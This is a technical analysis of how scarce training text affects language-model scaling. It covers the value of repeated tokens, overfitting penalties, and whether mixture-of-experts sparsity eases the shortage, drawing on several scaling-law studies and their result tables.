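The table compares four designs that each train on all 300 trillion tokens. Its figures are based on the simplified Chinchilla law with both exponents at 0.35 and an assumed compute multiplier of 5 for the sparse design. The last column gives the compute that a compute-optimal dense model would need to reach the same loss.

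| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) | Date on the fivefold trend | Dense compute for the same loss (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, compute-optimal | 20 | 2.7×10²⁸ | January 2028 | 2.7×10²⁸ |
| Sparse, compute-optimal | 100 | 5.4×10²⁷ | Start of 2027 | 2.7×10²⁸ |
| Dense, over-trained 5× | 100 | 5.4×10²⁷ | Start of 2027 | 4.3×10²⁷ |
| Sparse, over-trained 5× | 500 | 1.1×10²⁷ | Start of 2026 | 4.3×10²⁷ |

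The sparse model in the second row runs out of text a year before the dense model in the first, but by then it is as good as the dense model will be when it runs out. This is because the two models need about the same amount of text to reach the same loss. A developer who wanted only that level of quality could use the sparse model to reach it a year sooner, with a fifth of the compute.

Over-training brings the shortage forward without this benefit. The over-trained dense model uses the same compute and text as the compute-optimal sparse one, but only reaches the loss of a compute-optimal dense model trained on 120 trillion tokens. To match the first row while keeping its ratio of 100, it would need 750 trillion tokens, far more than the central estimate of the stock.

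A less ambitious target, matching a compute-optimal dense model trained with 10²⁷ FLOPs, causes no shortage under any of these designs. It takes about 58 trillion tokens with either compute-optimal design and 144 trillion with either over-trained one. Even the larger amount is within Epoch's central estimate, although the over-trained models would already have to repeat some of their text.

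## What happens to the extra demand once data are scarce?

The ratios so far assume that a developer can always find more fresh text. If it has only U unique tokens, a run with compute C and N active parameters has to go through them C/(6NU) times, so a smaller N means more repetition instead of more text. Repeated text improves a model less than fresh text does, and eventually makes it worse. The best model therefore has more active parameters than it would with unlimited text, and trains on fewer tokens per active parameter. Scarcity removes much of the extra demand that over-training and sparsity create. Without the extra data, moderately sparse models lose little, but heavily over-trained ones lose a lot.

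### What a repeated token is worth

The usual formula for the value of repeated text comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who published *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* in 2023. They replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with a smaller number of effective tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the formula as follows:

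D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that controls how fast their value decays. Early repeats count almost as much as fresh text, but later ones add less and less, and D_eff cannot exceed (1 + R*) × U. The next table uses R* = 15, in line with the upper limit that Villalobos and colleagues took from earlier work.

| Passes over the text | Effective tokens, as a multiple of the unique text | Value compared with the same number of fresh tokens |
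|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 32 | 14.1 | 44% |

This is the source of the common rule that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text.

The formula also shows how far a developer can over-train a dense model without new text. Suppose there is just enough unique text to train a compute-optimal model in one pass. Under the simplified Chinchilla law with both exponents at 0.35, smaller models need the following numbers of passes over that text to reach the same loss.

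| Model size relative to compute-optimal | Fresh tokens needed | Passes needed instead | Compute with fresh text | Compute with repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1.4× | 1.4 | 1.03× | 1.04× |
| Half | 2.5× | 2.6 | 1.25× | 1.29× |
| A third | 6.1× | 7.2 | 2.0× | 2.4× |
| A quarter | 16× | No number is enough | 4.1× | – |

Halving the model takes only slightly more compute with repeated text than with fresh text. A model a quarter of the compute-optimal size would need the equivalent of slightly more than 16 times the unique text, but repetition can supply at most 16 times when R* is 15.

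### Larger models for fewer passes

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. The effective-data formula leaves out this effect, called overfitting, so in the formula extra passes never do harm. Lovelace and colleagues, at Cornell University, trained hundreds of dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. They found that each additional pass did more damage than the one before, and that the damage was greater for larger models and smaller datasets.

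They described this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/((1 + R)U)^β + P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and the last term holds the harm they do.

The penalty grows with model size, so it may seem to favour small models. At fixed compute it does the opposite. Because N(1 + R) equals C/(6U), the penalty can be rewritten as

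P × (C/(6U²) − N/U)

which falls as N rises. A larger model overfits more per pass, but it makes so many fewer passes that it overfits less overall.

To test this, the team trained the model that each of three laws recommended for a given budget. The table gives each model's size, number of passes over the data, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Law with overfitting penalty |
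|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5×10¹⁸ FLOPs | 280 million, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 390 million, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2×10¹⁹ FLOPs | 700 million, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes: 17.73 |

The largest model performed best each time. Its runs processed between 0.7 and 3.6 tokens per parameter, including repeats, compared with 7 to 11 for the models sized by the Chinchilla law. The 700-million-parameter model appears in both lower rows. Going from five passes to ten doubled its training compute and raised its perplexity from 18.48 to 20.44.

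Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more passes. Their law also discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text, using the same kind of decaying formula. With their constant of 5.31, a model five times the compute-optimal size counts as only 3.8 times that size. Lovelace and colleagues traced this discount to the law's Chinchilla constants, which the earlier team had taken from DeepMind's runs instead of its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the earlier team's single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the discount on extra parameters almost vanished, and the two studies agreed.

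The best number of passes also depends on regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages memorisation. One common method is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero. Raising it tenfold cut the coefficient P by about 70%, but also raised the loss on fresh text. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the law's predicted optimum under ordinary weight decay was 3 billion parameters and 2 passes, which gave a perplexity of 23.13. Under strong weight decay, it was 1 billion parameters and 6 passes, which gave 20.34. Better regularisation therefore makes smaller models and more repetition worthwhile again.

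*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore treats regularisation as a third way to use extra compute, besides more passes and more parameters. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that Lovelace and colleagues' recommendations are suboptimal because the team used the same training settings for all model sizes. The direction of the team's result is fairly certain, since they trained and compared the recommended models. The best number of passes for a frontier model remains uncertain, because their budgets were more than a million times smaller than those of the largest known runs.

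### Does sparsity ease the shortage?

Nesov claimed that sparse and dense models need the same amount of text to reach the same loss, and concluded that sparsity does nothing to relieve a shortage of text. A commenter on his post accepted the claim but not the conclusion, because a developer short of text does not have to aim for the same loss. It can train a model with far more total parameters on the same text with the same compute. Meta, for example, could have trained a model with 8 trillion total and about 400 billion active parameters on the 15 trillion tokens it used for Llama 3 405B.

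The simplified law supports the commenter. If the idle experts make a model as good as a dense one with four times its active parameters, adding them to a compute-optimal dense model lowers the loss to a level that a larger compute-optimal dense model would need 3.4 times as much compute and 1.8 times as much text to reach. The developer needs no extra text for this, and the additional tokens it would use if text were unlimited would lower the loss only a little further. A dense model with four times as many parameters would reach the same loss on the same text, but with four times the compute. So sparsity saves compute, which the developer can use to make up for missing text.

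Nesov replied that repetition changes which sparse model is best. If the text is fixed, the extra tokens that sparser models need are repeats. The best active size therefore rises for every design once training would take about five passes or more, and it rises most for the sparsest designs, which would otherwise use the most tokens. In his example, based on Apple's experiments at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best models at the various levels of sparsity would need 12 to 31 passes over 2 billion unique tokens. The sparsest models do best with unlimited text, but from the shape of the loss curves, he suggested that with this much repetition, models with 90 to 95% of their experts idle might beat those with 98% idle, whatever their active size.

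The commenter doubted that the curves showed this, but also expected some limit to useful sparsity. Nesov granted that a model with 90% of its experts idle would still beat a dense one, which is enough to support the commenter's main point. Both think moderate sparsity helps when text is scarce, but they disagree about whether a shortage makes extreme sparsity worse than moderate sparsity.

### Sparse models overfit sooner

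Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, measured overfitting in sparse models directly. They trained dense and sparse models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters on about 20 tokens per active parameter. They kept the number of tokens fixed and cut the amount of unique text, so that the models made from 1 to more than 1,000 passes over it. Each sparse model matched its dense counterpart in active parameters and tokens processed, as in the commenter's proposal but at a smaller scale.

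The dense models began to do slightly worse at 8 passes and the sparse ones at 4. The sparse models still did better than the dense ones up to 16 passes, but did worse at 32. For the smallest size, the team repeated the comparison with five random starting points, using a sparse model that has 244 million total parameters and activates 4 of its 64 experts. On fresh text, the sparse model's average loss on held-out text was 4.46, compared with 4.81 for the dense model. After 32 passes over a thirty-second of the text, the sparse model's loss was 6.32 and the dense model's was 5.48.

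Overfitting followed total parameters, not active ones. A dense model with 194 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as sparse models with 158 and 244 million in total, although those had only 82 million active. This suggests changing the law of Lovelace and colleagues to use total parameters in the penalty. The sparse model in the five-run comparison has 3.0 times as many total parameters as the dense one, so its penalty should be 3.0 times as large. The measured increase in loss was 1.86 for the sparse model and 0.67 for the dense one, a ratio of 2.8. The match is good on average, but the ratio varies by type of text, from 1.6 for computer code to 3.9 for Reddit posts.

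With this change, the law gives Nesov's argument a mechanism. Suppose that idle parameters count as much as active ones in both the size term and the penalty. At a fixed active size, adding experts lowers A/N_total^α by less and less, while P × R × N_total/U keeps rising in a straight line. The best total size is then proportional to

(U/R)^(1/(1+α))

On fresh text R is zero, so there is no penalty and more experts always help. Once the model repeats its text, adding experts beyond a certain number makes it worse. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of repeats cuts the best total model size by about 40%. No team has fitted this combined law to sparse models, so the law supports the direction of Nesov's argument but not his figures.

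Jha and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Routers settle early, and by the end of training, more than 95% of tokens went to the same top expert as they had 200 steps before. An expert that processes a sixteenth of a small dataset therefore trains on much the same tokens on every pass. But this can't be the whole explanation, because dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making the routing any less stable. Dropout seems to work by stopping the model from relying on any one expert.

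With strong dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 passes over the data. But strong dropout made results worse when there was little repetition, and no method made repeated text as good as fresh text. Weight decay had almost no effect, but Jha and colleagues raised it only to 0.4, while Lovelace and colleagues got their 70% reduction with a value of 1.0, so the two results may not conflict.

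A second conflict matters more for small over-trained models. In the simplest law of Lovelace and colleagues, the penalty for repetition depends on parameters divided by unique tokens. For the same number of passes, a model trained on 400 tokens per parameter should have a twentieth of the penalty of one trained on 20, so over-trained models should tolerate repetition well. But when Jha and colleagues raised tokens per parameter from 20 to 80 in their smallest models, they found nearly the same response to repetition, where the law predicts a fourfold reduction in the penalty. Until someone repeats this with larger models, it would be unwise to assume that a high ratio of tokens to parameters protects a model from overfitting.

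All of these models are small, and their losses are high even for their size. According to the paper's settings, the learning rate was still rising during about the first half of the smallest runs, which may have affected how those models responded to repetition. Developers also rarely repeat all their data equally. When Jha and colleagues repeated only scientific papers and mixed them with fresh web text, the repetition did much less harm than when the papers made up the whole dataset. Fresh web text did not similarly reduce the harm from repeating computer code.

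Current sparse designs can reach the point where repeating data starts to hurt them. At a compute budget where a compute-optimal dense model would use all of its unique text once, a sparse model whose best ratio of tokens to active parameters is four times higher would make two passes over the same text, which does little harm. A model with Kimi K2's ratio, 24 times the dense one, would make 4.9 passes.

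### Equal parameters, compute and text

The sparse models in those experiments had more total parameters than the dense ones. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun and several universities, instead compares sparse and dense models with the same total parameters and the same compute.

With 2 billion parameters and 9.1×10²⁰ FLOPs, the best sparse model used 20% of its parameters per token and trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model. Its loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's and came within 0.0049 of that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times as much compute. Sparse models beat the dense one when they used about 15% to 48% of their parameters per token.

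The team then limited the sparse models to the text that the dense model had used. For models with 7 billion parameters, this was 68 billion tokens, so a sparse model using 20% of its parameters had to make about five passes over the text. The models with 3 and 7 billion parameters made between 1.7 and 8.3 passes. Losses rose slightly, but the sparse models still beat the dense ones, and the best share of active parameters stayed near 20%. At 7 billion parameters, however, more than two passes always gave worse results than fresh text.

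This fits the finding that overfitting depends on total parameters. The sparse models here had no more parameters to memorise with than the dense ones, so they could train for several more passes before overfitting. But the experiment can't settle the dispute between Nesov and the commenter, because both had in mind sparser models that are also larger.

The dense baseline may also have been weak, since it had 7 billion parameters and trained on only about 10 tokens per parameter, half the usual ratio. The benchmark results are less favourable to repetition than the losses. Reusing text lowered the best sparse model's score on 11 of 16 listed benchmarks. Its MMLU score fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four options, while its score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, rose from 35.6% to 48.9%. The only dense model listed used almost twice as much compute, so these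 results can't show which design does better on benchmarks with equal resources.

An experiment could settle the dispute by fixing both compute and unique text, then varying active size separately at each level of sparsity. At 10²⁰ FLOPs and 2 billion unique tokens, 12 to 31 passes correspond to active sizes of about 700 to 270 million parameters, so the experiment would also need larger models. Dropout, weight decay and learning rate would need tuning for each design, since settings that suit dense models could make sparse ones look worse than they are. If the lowest loss were higher with 98% of experts idle than with 90%, Nesov would be right. Five levels of sparsity and six sizes make 30 runs, or 3×10²¹ FLOPs before tuning, which is less than a tenth of the compute Ant Group used for the dense half of its Ling comparison.

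### Reasoning may need more text per parameter

Loss may also be the wrong measure for choosing how sparse to make a model when text is limited. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of sparse models on 125 billion tokens each, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. When they added experts without changing the active size, training loss kept falling and the models got better at answering trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models improved up to a point and then got worse.

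Accuracy on mathematics peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this dataset. At the same ratio, models that used more experts for each token did better. Models with few active parameters did best with many idle experts, but among those with more active parameters, denser designs scored higher on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on the problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised scores, but neither removed the decline. The team thinks that reasoning needs more computation per token, and that spreading a fixed amount of text over more experts leaves each one with too little to learn from.

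The commenter's model with 8 trillion parameters would train on 1.9 tokens per total parameter, about a tenth of that optimum. It might reach a much lower loss than Llama 3 405B but still reason worse than a version with fewer experts. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are close to the optimum, at about 16 and 21 tokens per total parameter. However, the optimum comes from experiments on small models, which are weak evidence about models with a trillion parameters.

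Nakamura and colleagues did not vary repetition, so it is unclear whether repeated tokens count towards the 20. They saw a similar pattern in programming, where 95 billion of the 125 billion tokens came from four passes over a collection of Python code. However, they did not train matching models on fresh code. They expect that with more text, sparser models could become the best choice for reasoning too.

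### Counting repetition once

Epoch's stock of 300 trillion tokens consists of about 100 trillion unique tokens, each counted three times. A forecaster can compare the number of tokens a run processes with the 300 trillion, or start from the 100 trillion unique tokens and work out how many passes the run needs. Using 300 trillion as U in the effective-data formula counts the repetition twice. At four passes, that mistake gives about 1,100 trillion effective tokens instead of 370 trillion.

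The adjustment for repetition, a factor of 2 to 5, also rests on experiments with dense models. The central estimate of three passes looks reasonable for sparse models too, since those studied by Jha and colleagues began to degrade at four. A factor of five looks too high for sparse models unless developers find a form of regularisation that works at scale.

Scarcity changes the best design for a training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOPs. With unlimited text, a sparse model with an optimum of 100 tokens per active parameter would have 9.1 trillion active parameters and train on 910 trillion tokens, equivalent to about nine passes over the 100 trillion available. If the developer stops at four passes, the model has 21 trillion active parameters and trains on 19 tokens for each. That is about the same ratio as for a compute-optimal dense model, so sparsity no longer adds to the demand for data. Under the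 simplified law with a compute multiplier of 5, the lack of fresh text raises the loss by as much as losing about a quarter of the compute would.

The effective-data formula would slightly favour nine passes over four, but it leaves out overfitting, and the experiments with sparse models suggest stopping earlier. Stopping earlier means using a model with 2.3 times as many active parameters, so every token it serves takes 2.3 times as much compute. Developers over-train their models to avoid this extra compute.
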